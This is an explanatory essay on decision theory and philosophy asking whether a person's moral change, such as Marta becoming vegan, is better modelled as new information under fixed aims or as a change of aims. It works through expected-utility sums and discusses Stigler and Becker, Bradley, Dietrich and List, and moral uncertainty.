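# Can moral change be modelled as optimisation of a fixed objective?

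## What counts as an objective, and as a change in it

Moral change is a change in what a person or a society treats as right or wrong, as when a person gives up meat on ethical grounds or a country that profited from the slave trade outlaws it. Anyone who explains conduct by its aims has to ask whether the person or country pursued the same aims with better information, or whether the aims changed. Philosophers and economists have argued over this for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers want to know whether a machine would keep the goals it started with. An agent's objective is what its choices aim at, and the agent optimises that objective by picking the available option that serves it best.

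Suppose Marta ate meat last year but refuses it this year because she thinks it wrong to make animals suffer for a meal. Two accounts fit this change in her behaviour equally well. On the fixed-objective account, Marta was always against causing needless suffering but did not know how farmers keep pigs. Once she found out, the same aim led her to a different choice. On the changed-objective account, she cared little or not at all about the suffering of pigs for its own sake last year, but now she cares about it.

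### Preferences, utilities and credences

A preference is a comparison between two options. For example, Marta prefers lentils to pork if she would rather have the lentils. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and complete (for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent). If an agent's preferences meet these conditions and a few more technical ones, a utility function can represent them by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. These numbers have no natural unit or zero.

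Most choices also depend on how the world happens to be, and for that the theory needs credences. A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by the credence that it will come about, and added up:

EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + p(S₂) · u(O₂) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the ways the world might be, and O₁, O₂ and so on are the outcomes of act A in each of them. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates the formula with someone deciding whether to spend a year on a boat, whose credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5. A year on a seaworthy boat has utility 200, a year on a leaky one 20, and a year at home 100. The expected utility of sailing is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for staying home, so the person should sail.

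Suppose she stays at home after all. A surveyor's report may have lowered her confidence in the boat, or she may have come to like home more. The difficulty of telling a change in belief from a change in preference arises throughout the subject.

| | Credence that the boat is sound | Utility of home | Expected utility of sailing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 100 | 110 | Sail |
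| After a bad survey | 0.4 | 100 | 92 | Stay |
| After a change of taste | 0.5 | 120 | 110 | Stay |

An onlooker who sees only that she stayed at home cannot tell the last two rows apart. A change in circumstances, such as someone else buying the boat, would also keep her at home without changing her credences or utilities.

### Derived and fundamental preferences

Suppose someone offers you one of two lottery tickets, and you are indifferent because you have no reason to favour either. Then you hear the winning number on the radio and see it printed on the left-hand ticket. Your preference between the tickets changes, and you now strongly want that one, but your aim is still to win, as it was before you heard the number.

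The preference for the left-hand ticket is derived: you hold it because of a more fundamental preference (for winning over losing) together with a belief (that this ticket wins). A fundamental preference is one that a person does not hold because of any other preference. The change of belief follows a rule known as conditioning. When new evidence E arrives, the new credence in a claim H is the credence that H already had on the supposition that E is true:

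P_new(H) = P_old(H given E)

Before the broadcast, your credence that the left-hand ticket would win may have been one in a million, but your credence that it would win *if* the announcer read out its number was already close to 1. When you hear the number, your credence that the ticket has won rises to that second figure, and the ticket's expected utility rises with it. The utilities of winning and losing don't change. On the fixed-objective account, Marta's refusal of meat is like choosing the left-hand ticket.

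New information often comes before a change in fundamental preferences too, which makes real cases harder to classify than the lottery. Suppose a man learns that his brother has died, and for years he has no wish to hear music. He had not been listening to music in order to achieve something that his brother's death made impossible. The news affected what he cares about without giving him the kind of reason found in the lottery case. So even if Marta's change began with a documentary about pig farms, we still don't know whether the film gave her information relevant to her old aims or changed the aims themselves.

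Some preferences are both derived and fundamental. A person may object to cruelty to animals for its own sake and also because she believes it makes people cruel to each other. If she lost that belief, she would still object, but less strongly. At least some preferences must be fundamental, although circumstances upset even simple tastes so easily that one might doubt it. If every preference rested on another, the chain of reasons would be either endless, which a finite mind could not hold, or circular, which would give no reason for any of the preferences. People who have to justify a taste also commonly find that they soon reach a point where they just like one thing better.

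### How a fixed objective can always be found

There is a cheap way to defend the fixed-objective account. Let the things that Marta has preferences about be whole histories of her life, and give her this utility function:

u(eats meat last year, refuses it this year) = 1

u(any other history) = 0

Marta has maximised this function perfectly, and it has never changed. A similar function can be written for a person who gives up meat and goes back to it every Tuesday. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes the general point that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also from AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that merely twitches, which also counts as maximising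 expected utility. Such a function has no predictive value, because nobody could have written Marta's down without already knowing what she did, and it leaves open what she will eat next year.

The same problem arises in decision theory. Transitivity is supposed to rule out cycles, such as preferring b to a, c to b, and a to c. But as Thoma explains, one can always remove the cycle by relabelling the outcomes. The first a becomes "a when the alternative is b" and the last becomes "a when the alternative is c". These are different outcomes, so the preferences no longer form a cycle. Without some limit on how finely one may describe outcomes, the theory could end up permitting any preferences.

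Thoma reports several proposed limits on when two outcomes count as different. John Broome, writing in 1991, would count them as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would require that they differ in some quality the agent cares about, where the caring must amount to more than a preference between those outcomes. James Dreier would require only that the agent does, in some circumstances, strictly prefer one to the other. Marta's two-line function treats meat eaten last year and meat eaten this year as different goods. Pettit's rule excludes this, because she cares about pigs, not the date. Broome's rule probably excludes it as well, since a preference based on the bare date looks irrational. Dreier's is more permissive, because a convert may well prefer a meat meal in her past to one in her future. Under either of the stricter rules, a defender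 of the fixed objective has to claim that the two years differ in some way Marta had reason to care about all along, such as in what she believed about farms, and that claim could be false.

A subtler version of the trick writes the process of change into the function. It turns up in online discussions of AI in a very compact form. Let v stand for the values people currently hold and x for some other feature of the world, and let

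U(v, x) = v · x

In Marta's case, let x be the number of meat meals she eats, and let v be +1 while she has her old values and −1 once she has the new ones. With v at +1, more meat scores higher; with v at −1, less does. Her choices reverse and U stays constant. Replace v with a complete account of how she will develop over her lifetime, and a single unchanging function covers every moral change she will ever undergo. (The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended stable tastes with more substantial means than this.)

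If Marta optimised the function in full, she would choose her values as well as her meals, and would pick whichever values gave the best score to the life she was already leading. A heavy meat-eater would have a reason to avoid turning against meat, because the product of two positive numbers is larger than the product of a positive and a negative one.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains what has gone wrong. His targets were welfare economists who hoped to compare the wellbeing of different people by putting everything that makes their preferences differ into one function common to all. Broome distinguishes object variables, which stand for the things a person has preferences about, from causal variables, which stand for the influences that shape those preferences. He writes U(x; φ), with the objects before the semicolon and the causes after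 it. One of his examples is a person who cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she ages:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Here c is comfort, e is excitement and t is age. If she has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and logarithms are to base 10, U is 1.25 at age 25 and 1.5 at age 50. Multiplying the whole function by 100/t does not change how it ranks mixtures of comfort and excitement at any given age, but its value now falls from 5 at 25 to 3 at 50. Both functions describe the same preferences and the same effect of age on them, so we cannot infer from either whether she welcomes old age. Each function represents a separate ordering for each value of the causal variable, age, rather than a single ordering.

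The same argument rules out v · x as a description of Marta. Subtracting 1,000v from it leaves the ranking of meals unchanged for each value of v, but the new values now score higher where the old ones did before, as long as she eats fewer than 1,000 meat meals. Since we can reverse this comparison without changing how she ranks meals, the formula contains no information about how she ranks one set of values against the other. It records that she had one ordering and later had another, as the changed-objective account holds.

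Broome allows that a cause of preference can also be an object of preference. People do care about what sort of people they become. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, defend the idea of preferences over situations whose description includes someone's preferences, and find it less problematic than its critics had supposed. In some more ordinary cases, v also belongs in the function. If Marta's real aim is to eat what her friends eat, she will give up meat when they do, and her objective will not have changed. But this claim about her aim could turn out to be false, since it implies that she will go back to meat if her friends do. Justifying a constant function of this kind therefore takes evidence about Marta, which algebra cannot provide.

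### Behavioural and mental readings of preference

How substantive the question is depends on what a utility function is. The behavioural reading treats it as a summary of choices. In the strictest version, which many economists favour, a person prefers one thing to another if and only if she chose it when the other was available. A related view draws on representation theorems, which prove that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Thoma calls those who conclude that utilities are only a convenient way to represent preferences constructivists. Realists hold that utility measures something in the mind, such as the strength of a desire.

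The same division exists over credences. In slides that accompany a draft paper of the same title, Elliott (2026) contrasts the constructivist, who treats probabilities as devices for representing patterns in preferences, with the realist, who treats credence as a psychological quantity that helps to cause those preferences. The paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, discusses theories that determine the same preferences but are not all psychologically equivalent.

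If a utility function only summarises what Marta ate, then any two functions that fit her meals are equally good, and it makes no sense to ask which one is really hers. The last two rows of the boat table would differ only in how they describe the same behaviour. A behaviourist can give the question some meaning by also counting what she *would* choose in other circumstances. This helps a good deal, because the two-line function no longer fits automatically once it has to cover thousands of hypothetical meals. But a function can still be made to fit by adding detail to the outcomes, and the choices of someone who hides her preferences or acts against them are misleading evidence of what she prefers.

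On the mental reading, beliefs and desires are states that produce behaviour, and either can change while the other stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a theory of beliefs and desires as much as a theory of choice. Most philosophers have moved towards this reading. Thoma notes that they usually reject the strictest behavioural view because it leaves preferences unable to explain choices. On that view, "she chose it because she preferred it" just means "she chose it because she chose it". The mental reading also makes evidence from outside the kitchen relevant, including what Marta said about bullfighting years ago and how she treats her dog. However, nobody can observe mental states directly, and people report their own motives badly. There may also be no fact to find, if Marta had no settled view about pigs last year. A person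 can also make a vague aim more definite, so that it covers new cases. Philosophers call this specification, and it doesn't fit neatly into either account.

### Three tests

No published source offers an agreed procedure for deciding between the two accounts in a given case. The tests below were devised for this report, for use on the cases in the following sections. They all assume the mental reading.

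**Prediction.** Do the earlier aims and the new evidence together predict the change? To apply this test, one has to state the earlier aims without using the change itself as evidence for them. Suppose that last year Marta paid extra for free-range eggs and reported a neighbour for chaining up his dog. She was then already averse to animal suffering, so news about pig farms should have led her to change her diet. If she had spent her holidays at bullfights, we could predict very little from the news. A successful prediction shows that a fixed objective is sufficient to explain the change, but Marta may have changed for another reason, such as marrying a vegetarian whose outlook she came to share. An aim as vague as "to do what is right" is compatible with any outcome, so a success is informative only if the stated aim could have failed to predict the change. A failed prediction doesn't prove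 that the aims changed, since habit and weakness of will often keep people from acting on what they know.

The **same facts** test is whether the earlier self would have made the later self's choice if she had known the same facts. It holds the person constant and varies only her information. Nobody can rerun Marta's life, but an experimenter can give the facts to some people and withhold them from others who are otherwise similar. Marta's history may also be evidence. If she knew the facts for years and still ate bacon, that counts heavily against the idea that she lacked information. The test's weakness is that telling people something may change what they care about, as in the example of the bereaved brother, so that the person who has the facts is no longer the earlier self. People also disagree about what counts as a fact. That pigs feel pain is an ordinary fact, while "the pain of pigs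 matters morally" is a moral claim, though a person may be uncertain about it in the way she is uncertain about the weather. If people can learn such claims as they learn ordinary facts, the fixed-objective account will pass this test far more often.

An agent generally has reason to welcome learning, and to resist a change of aims that would lead her later self to neglect her present ones. One test is therefore whether the earlier self would have welcomed the change or tried to prevent it. Suppose a free and reliable survey could tell the sailor whether the boat is sound before she has to choose. She would sail if it was sound and otherwise stay at home, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, against 110 without the survey, so she should want the information. Suppose instead that a few months among home-loving relatives would raise her utility for staying at home to 120.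 She would then stay, but by her *present* utilities staying is worth only 100, against 110 for sailing, so she has a reason to keep away from those relatives.

Real people are less tidy. Some avoid information that they expect to find painful or inconvenient, and they may do so even if their aims never change. Others, like a selfish man who would like to be kinder, welcome a change in what they fundamentally care about. Whether someone would welcome a change can also depend on how one describes it. A year ago, Marta might have been glad to hear that she would act on better knowledge, but dismayed to hear that she would refuse her mother's Sunday roast.

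The tests can conflict. Suppose Marta knew about pig farms for ten years but kept eating pork until a month after her daughter was born. She says she had always hoped to become someone who would stop. Her hope is evidence for the fixed-objective account, but the ten years are evidence against it. Unless there is some sign that inattention or habit kept her from acting on a concern she already had, the ten years should probably count for more, because people often welcome new aims.

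## One person becomes vegan, described as learning

Suppose that Marta goes further than refusing meat and becomes vegan, which means that she eats nothing that comes from an animal. The fixed-objective account can describe this with three numbers that stay the same throughout. A meat meal is worth 5 to her, a plant meal is worth 3, and causing an animal to suffer costs her 6. (Eggs and milk would need sums of their own, but these would work the same way.) Only p changes, her credence that the animal she eats suffered:

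EU(meat) = 5 − 6p

EU(plant) = 3

Last year p was 0.2, so a meat meal was worth 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 and she ate meat. This year p is 0.8, so a meat meal is worth 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 and she eats plants. She switches when her credence p passes one third, where 5 − 6p equals 3, the value of a plant meal.

Because of this threshold, a sudden change of diet is poor evidence of a sudden change of aims. Marta's credence that animals suffer could rise slowly for years without changing what she eats, then pass one third in an afternoon, and her friends would call it a conversion. Passing the threshold need not take much evidence. Conditioning multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A credence of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, and one third means odds of 1 to 2, so evidence only twice as likely if animals suffer as if they don't would bring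 her to the threshold. Reaching 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, from 0.2 would take evidence sixteen times as likely.

Last year, Marta would also have welcomed the chance to learn for certain whether the animals suffer. She gave a probability of 0.2 to the answer being yes, in which case she would eat plants, for a utility of 3, and 0.8 to its being no, in which case she would eat meat, for a utility of 5. Her expected utility with the answer was therefore 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6, against 3.8 without it, so she should have been willing to give up as much as 0.8 in utility to know.

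| Credence that the animal suffers | Meat meal | Plant meal | Choice | Value of knowing for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 3 | Meat | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | Either | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | Plants | 0.4 |

Information about meat is worth most to her when she is undecided, and it is worth nothing to someone who is already certain. In practice, though, many people avoid it even when it is free.

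This description of Marta is falsifiable, which is a point in its favour. Someone who revises her beliefs by conditioning cannot expect evidence to raise or lower her credence on average. If her credence is now 0.2, the credences she might end up with must also average 0.2, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose Marta hears that a film turns nine in ten viewers with beliefs and tastes like hers into vegans. If she expected the film to work by giving her evidence, she would have to think it 0.9 likely that her credence would end up at one third or higher, the level at which she becomes vegan, and the average would then be at least 0.3. So either the film's reputation should have raised her credence before she watched it, or the film works by some means other than evidence.

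### Stable tastes

Economists have tried to explain far more than diets in this way. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposes that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone, so economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take to mean that argument is useless once it comes down to a difference of taste. Stigler and Becker preferred the reading that one doesn't argue over tastes for the same reason that one doesn't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They admitted that they could not prove their proposal directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains.

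They began by changing what the tastes are for. In their theory a household doesn't want the things it buys for their own sake. It combines them with time and skill to produce what they call commodities, such as health or the enjoyment of music:

U = U(Z₁, Z₂, …), where each Z depends on goods, time, skill and other inputs

The function U stays fixed. Each commodity Z has a "shadow price", which is the money and time the household needs to produce a little more of it. When people gain knowledge or skill, shadow prices change, and so does what they buy.

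Addiction seems hard to explain if tastes are stable. The more good music a man hears, the more he tends to want, and the economist Alfred Marshall attributed this to a change in the man's tastes. Stigler and Becker answer that listening builds up skill. A practised listener enjoys an hour at a concert more than a beginner does, so the same enjoyment takes him less time and money, and he seeks more of it. With heroin, each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If he is unwilling to settle for much less euphoria, he increases his use even as his euphoria falls. On this account, heroin is addictive because demand hardly responds to price, whereas most people would say that addiction causes the unresponsive demand.

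Stigler and Becker treat fashion as a way of producing social distinction. The supply of distinction is limited, so when other people dress better, a person has to spend more to keep the standing he had. They conclude that a general rise in incomes should increase a person's spending on fashion by more than a rise in his own income alone would, and that people in rich countries should give fashion more attention than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are identical.

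They had a low opinion of explanations that appeal to changed tastes. Such explanations can fit any behaviour, because nothing limits how tastes might change, whereas an explanation based on prices must be consistent with the rule that people buy less of something when its price rises. They called changed tastes a "convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis had got stuck, and claimed that assuming them had never made any significant behaviour clearer.

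Stigler and Becker's theory supplies most of what an account of becoming vegan would need, though they did not discuss veganism. When writing about advertising, they point out that berries are not food for a person who doesn't know whether they are poisonous. Similarly, suppose that Marta always wanted dinners that hurt nobody. When she learned how farmers keep pigs, she learned that pork could not provide such a dinner. After a few months of practice she cooks lentils well, and a plant meal may be worth 4 to her instead of 3. The threshold then falls from one third to one sixth, so she would choose plants even at her old credence of 0.2, since 4 is more than 3.8. She would have a further reason to choose them if a vegan dinner brought her distinction among her friends. Stigler and Becker also argue that the old respond less than the young to lasting changes because they have fewer years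 in which to profit from new skills. A man who has roasted beef for forty years should therefore be slower to switch than his granddaughter, even if he shares her tastes.

Much of this is testable, and cheaper or better plant food probably does explain some changes in diet, but those changes aren't moral. For the moral part, the theory requires that the wish for a dinner that hurts nobody was already in U last year, and it offers no independent way to check this. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of how economists explain unstable preferences, argues that the charge of arbitrariness also applies to those who make it. An economist can always fit stable preferences to choices after the fact, as with Marta's two-line function, and if no observable influence has changed, he can suppose that a hidden one has. Jacobs's main example of a hidden influence is the skill that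 Stigler and Becker rely on. He concludes that, strictly speaking, whether preferences are stable is a matter of definition, though this holds at most on the behavioural reading of preference.

### New evidence and new prior beliefs

Stigler and Becker fold knowledge into prices, which makes it hard to see what exactly a person has to learn. The philosopher Richard Bradley gives beliefs a place of their own in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009). His classical conditioning model explains every change of preference by new information, while the agent's fundamental beliefs and desires stay as they were. The sums for Marta above are of this kind. His Jeffrey conditioning model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, lets the agent's prior beliefs change as well, but still holds her fundamental desires fixed. (A more general model lets the desires change too.)

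Ordinary conditioning assumes that the agent becomes certain of the evidence. Jeffrey's rule covers evidence that leaves her unsure, such as something half seen or half remembered:

P_new(H) = P_old(H given E) · P_new(E) + P_old(H given not-E) · P_new(not-E)

Let H be the claim that the animals suffer, and E the claim that some grainy footage shows normal practice on farms. Marta's credence in H is 0.9 given that E is true and 0.1 given that it is false. Her credence in E is initially 0.125, so her credence in H is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.2. After she watches the footage, her credence in E rises to 0.5, and her credence in H therefore also rises to 0.5. She stops eating meat, although she has not become certain of anything new.

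In that example, her probability for H given E stays the same. But a person can also revise that probability. Suppose Marta has known for ten years that farmers keep sows in narrow crates, and has always put the probability that a sow minds at only 0.2. One evening she thinks it over and, without learning anything new about sows, raises it to 0.8. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, also by Bradley, argues that such changes can be basic, meaning they need not follow from conditioning on any fact. This makes the fixed-objective account much harder to refute, because even someone who knew all the facts about farming for years may have changed only her beliefs.

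This leaves the explanation less constrained. Conditioning determines how far Marta's credence should move once the evidence is in, but no comparable rule determines when she should rethink what the evidence means. If we may give her whatever prior beliefs fit her choices, both last year and this year, then beliefs are as much of a crutch as Stigler and Becker said tastes were. Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, rather than a mechanical output of fixed desires and new information. That seems truer to Marta's evening of reflection. However, if she is making up her mind, it is less clear that only her beliefs are open to revision.

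### What it costs to keep tastes fixed

Suppose now that Marta never thought about pigs last year. Then she had no credence about whether they suffer, neither 0.2 nor any other value, and conditioning needs a credence to start from. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) raises this among several objections to explaining every change of preference by information. To keep Marta's aims fixed, we would have to attribute to her an opinion on a subject she had never considered.

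Another of their objections concerns temptation. A man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him, although he would learn nothing new about wine there. A vegan may avoid barbecues for the same reason. If her choices could change only when her beliefs did, she would have no need to, since she learns nothing about pigs from the smell of sausages and p stays at 0.8. A defender of fixed tastes can reply that eating a sausage while craving one is a different outcome from eating one calmly, and that the vegan assigned each its own utility all along. But then she must also have assigned utilities to eating sausages out of politeness, in a bad mood, and so on.

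Dietrich and List also point out that learning rules possibilities out, so many changes of preference would be irreversible if information caused them. This is less of a problem for someone who goes back to meat once, because new evidence on the other side, such as a credible report on a well-run farm, can lower p again. It is a serious problem if Marta is vegan from Monday to Saturday, eats her mother's roast every Sunday without a qualm, and hears no news about pigs in between.

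In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), a companion paper written earlier, Dietrich and List collect cases that they think learning does not explain satisfactorily. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. A man with racist preferences gives them up after becoming friends with a neighbour of another race. Drivers stop wanting large cars, although everyone already knew how much petrol these cars burn. The neighbour case is the least convincing, because the man may well have held false beliefs about people of that race and discovered that they were false. For the cars, Dietrich and List presume that fuel prices cannot fully explain the change in preferences, but they give no figures. The plane crash case is harder to explain by new information, because the businessman presumably already knew that he would die someday.

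Describing the outcomes more finely can make all these cases fit fixed preferences, but this keeps the theory of choice simple only by making the agent more complicated. Dietrich and List object that the result is psychologically implausible, since the agent needs beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described possibilities.

Dietrich and List suggest that anyone who wants to keep preferences fixed should distinguish the options themselves from the options as the agent perceives them. Somebody who sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white will be indifferent between them, and may come to prefer one when she notices the difference. Marta might see a pork chop as Sunday dinner when she is with her family and as part of a pig when she has just driven past a farm. If she always ranks Sunday dinner above lentils and lentils above part of a pig, her choices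 can go back and forth without any change in that ranking or any new information. Dietrich and List treat the choice between this description and one in which her preferences change as a question for psychology. The fixed-preference description seems strained if Marta already knew last year that she was eating part of a pig and didn't mind, because her new perception is then hard to distinguish from a new concern.

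### Aiming to do what is right

Many people who give up meat had known for years how farms work, and what they came to doubt was whether it was all right to ignore it. The fixed-objective account can accommodate them by moving the uncertainty. Marta's constant aim is now to do what is right, and she is uncertain about what that is. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord set out the standard way of calculating under moral uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The choiceworthiness of an option according to a moral theory is how strongly the theory favours it, and an option's expected choiceworthiness is

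EC(A) = C(T₁) · CW₁(A) + C(T₂) · CW₂(A) + …

where C(T₁) is the agent's credence in theory T₁ and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A if T₁ is true. Suppose that Marta is sure that pigs suffer. According to T₁, only human interests count, so meat scores 5 and plants score 3. According to T₂, the suffering of animals counts as well, so meat scores 5 − 6 = −1 and plants still score 3. With a credence of 0.2 in T₂, meat comes to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8.

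The figures and the switch at one third are the same as before, so we can't tell from Marta's meals whether she was unsure about pigs or about ethics, and would have to ask her. The sum also needs a common scale, because the harm in pork according to T₂ has to be comparable with the pleasure in it according to T₁, and philosophers disagree about whether different moral theories can be compared in this way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the formula only where theories can be compared, and otherwise use rules modelled on voting. They also propose the formula as advice on how to decide, which leaves open whether anyone's moral views actually develop like this.

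It is also unclear what Marta would be conditioning on, since a philosophical argument usually contains no new observation. It might show her that her reasons for not hurting dogs apply equally to pigs. But conditioning assumes that she already sees everything that follows from her beliefs, so she could learn nothing from such an argument. Bradley's Jeffrey conditioning model can represent the effect of such an argument as a change in her prior beliefs, but allowing such changes makes the model less constrained.

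In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith objects to the motive itself. He was arguing against philosophers who hold that a moral judgement does not motivate anyone by itself. They have to explain why good people's motives reliably change when their moral views do, and Smith thought they could explain this only by giving good people a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Such people would care about honesty, or about their own children, only because it is right to do so. Smith called this a fetish, because he thought good people care about their children directly. By the same reasoning, a vegan whose only fundamental aim was to do right would not care about pigs for their own sake, and would lose interest in them as soon as a better argument showed that caring about them wasn't required. If most ethical vegans care about the animals themselves, this version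 of the fixed-objective account misdescribes their motives, whether or not the motive it describes is a vice.

Hallvard Lillehammer, among others, has replied that the desire to do right is admirable as a backup motive. When Marta is tired and hungry and feels nothing for pigs, she may still refuse a burger because she thinks eating it is wrong, without being fetishistic. She can also care about pigs both for their own sake and because it is right to, since a preference can be both derived and fundamental. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir and James Dreier have suggested ways in which a wish to be moral could lead a person to care directly about what she judges to be right. Dreier describes this wish as a desire to have the right desires.

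That last reply answers Smith, but accepting it means giving up much of the fixed-objective account. If Marta's old wish to do right has led her to care about pigs, and she would still care about them if she lost that wish, she has a new fundamental preference.

One could go further and hold that all of Marta's desires follow her beliefs about what is good, which philosophers call the Desire-as-Belief thesis. *Desire Expectation Invariance* states it as the claim that a rational person desires a proposition exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. David Lewis, who formulated the thesis, also argued that it contradicts standard decision theory. Suppose Marta has a credence of 0.5 in A, the claim that she stays vegan, and a credence of 0.8 in G, the claim that her staying vegan is good, and that neither claim bears on the other. According to the thesis, she desires A to degree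 0.8. On the standard theory, becoming certain of A would not change how much she desires it, so her desire must also equal her credence in G on the supposition that A is true, which is 0.8 as well. Now suppose she learns only that at least one of A and G is true. Her credence in G rises to 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, but her credence in G given A is still 0.8, so her desire for A would have to equal both numbers.

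In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) look for ways around results like this one. They first consider the possibility that what is good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. *Desire Expectation Invariance* likewise finds that desires can follow expected goodness, with many levels of goodness, provided that the content of claims about value is not fixed. This solution is awkward for the fixed-objective account, because the words "do what is good" would stay the same while what they required of Marta changed with her state of mind. The expected-choiceworthiness sum avoids this problem because it requires only that she has a desire to do right, without treating every desire as a belief.

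### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps Marta's constant aim is to do whatever she would want if she were fully informed. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) develops the idea behind this in an account of what is good for a person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, which reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his body and situation, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him. On Smith's related account, people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which includes having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. Smith expects fully rational people to agree.

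On this version, Marta wanted pork last year as Lonnie wanted milk, but a better-informed Marta would have advised her against it. This explains why she now sees her old diet as a mistake. It also avoids giving her the motive that Smith objected to, since the informed Marta can care about pigs directly.

Becoming informed may change what a person wants in more than one direction. A year of work in a slaughterhouse might leave Marta indifferent to pigs, and a year at an animal sanctuary might leave her devoted to them, even if she learned nothing false in either place. If the order in which she learned things affected what she ended up wanting, there would be no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything. Even if there were one, Railton and Smith were describing a standard for judging what people want or do, and that standard can stay the same while a person's aims change.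 Lonnie is trying to get some milk, not to do what an informed Lonnie would advise. To show that Marta's *aim* was constant, one would need evidence that she cared last year about what she would want if she knew more, such as evidence that she sought out criticism of her habits and acted on it.

### Learning what one values

Some participants in online discussions of AI propose instead that people are uncertain about their own values and learn about them much as they learn about anything else. This fits how people often talk. Someone may say that he thought he wanted to be a lawyer until he tried it, or that he spent years chasing a promotion only because his father would have wanted it. On this proposal, feelings such as pleasure and disgust are evidence about a person's values. If Marta enjoys bacon, that is some evidence that she values eating it, and if she feels uneasy outside a slaughterhouse,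 that is some evidence that she values the animals.

Feelings can have other causes, though, and a sensible learner allows for them. A wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain once you know the sprinkler was on. Similarly, Marta may discount her pleasure in bacon because she has eaten it every Sunday since she was four. She might also discount her unease at the slaughterhouse if the sight of blood in a hospital upsets her just as much. On this view, she may have valued the animals all along and only gradually found out.

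Critics in the same discussions see no need for a hidden value that stays constant. When someone tries a new food and likes it, he has learned what it tastes like, and it adds nothing to say that he had liked it all his life. People say things like "I used to care about that and now I don't" without meaning that they were once mistaken about themselves. Those who made the proposal claim only that people reason *as though* they had values to discover, and leave open whether such values exist. Two people with the same feelings could also disagree about which to trust and which to explain away, and further evidence might not settle the disagreement.

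The critics seem right, at least where the supposed value left no trace before the change. If Marta hid in her room at the age of ten when the lorry came for her uncle's pigs, and as an adult always changed the subject when someone mentioned farms, then we can reasonably say that she discovered a concern she already had. If she showed no such signs, a hidden concern explains nothing about her earlier life, and it is simpler to say that she began to care.

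## The same person, described as acquiring a new aim

Marta's story also works if her beliefs never move. Suppose she has thought for years that the animal on her plate probably suffered, with a credence of 0.8, and that what changed was how much she minded. Let w be the cost she places on an animal's suffering. Before that cost, a meat meal is still worth 5 to her, and a plant meal is still worth 3:

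EU(meat) = 5 − 0.8w

EU(plant) = 3

Last year w was 1, so a meat meal was worth 4.2 and she ate meat. This year w is 6, so a meat meal is worth 0.2 and she eats plants. She switches when w passes 2.5, where the two meals are worth the same, so here too a slow change in w can produce a sudden conversion.

Marta's meals depend only on her credence multiplied by the cost. She eats meat while that product is below 2 and plants once it is above 2. In the learning version the product rose from 1.2 to 4.8, and in this version it rises from 0.8 to 4.8. It would also have risen from 1.2 to 4.8 if her credence had gone from 0.4 to 0.8 while the cost went from 3 to 6. She may therefore have both learned something and come to care more, and we can't tell from her diet how much each contributed.

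The versions differ in what last year's Marta should have thought of the change. By her old values a plant meal is worth 3 and a meat meal 4.2, so she loses 1.2 each time she replaces meat with plants, or 360 a year if she used to eat meat 300 times a year. She therefore had a reason to avoid whatever was going to change her. This year's Marta is glad of the change, because by her new values she gains 2.8 from each replacement. But someone whose w had fallen from 6 to 1 would be just as glad to be eating meat again, so Marta's approval afterwards is no evidence that she learned anything.

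### Telling the two versions apart

This year, Marta has a credence of 0.8 and a cost of 6 in both versions, so she is the same in every respect the theory covers. No offer we make her now could show which version happened. If a reliable inspector told her that the pigs on some farm live and die without suffering, she would go back to eating pork from that farm in either version, because 5 is more than 3. This would show that she still responds to facts, but not that facts made her vegan.

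The evidence therefore has to come from last year, or from people who resemble her as she was then.

| Last year | Learning version (credence 0.2, cost 6) | New-aim version (credence 0.8, cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary meat meal | Worth 3.8: she eats it | Worth 4.2: she eats it |
| Meat from an animal that she knows suffered | Worth −1: she refuses it | Worth 4: she eats it |
| Finding out for certain whether the animal suffered | Worth 0.8 | Worth nothing |
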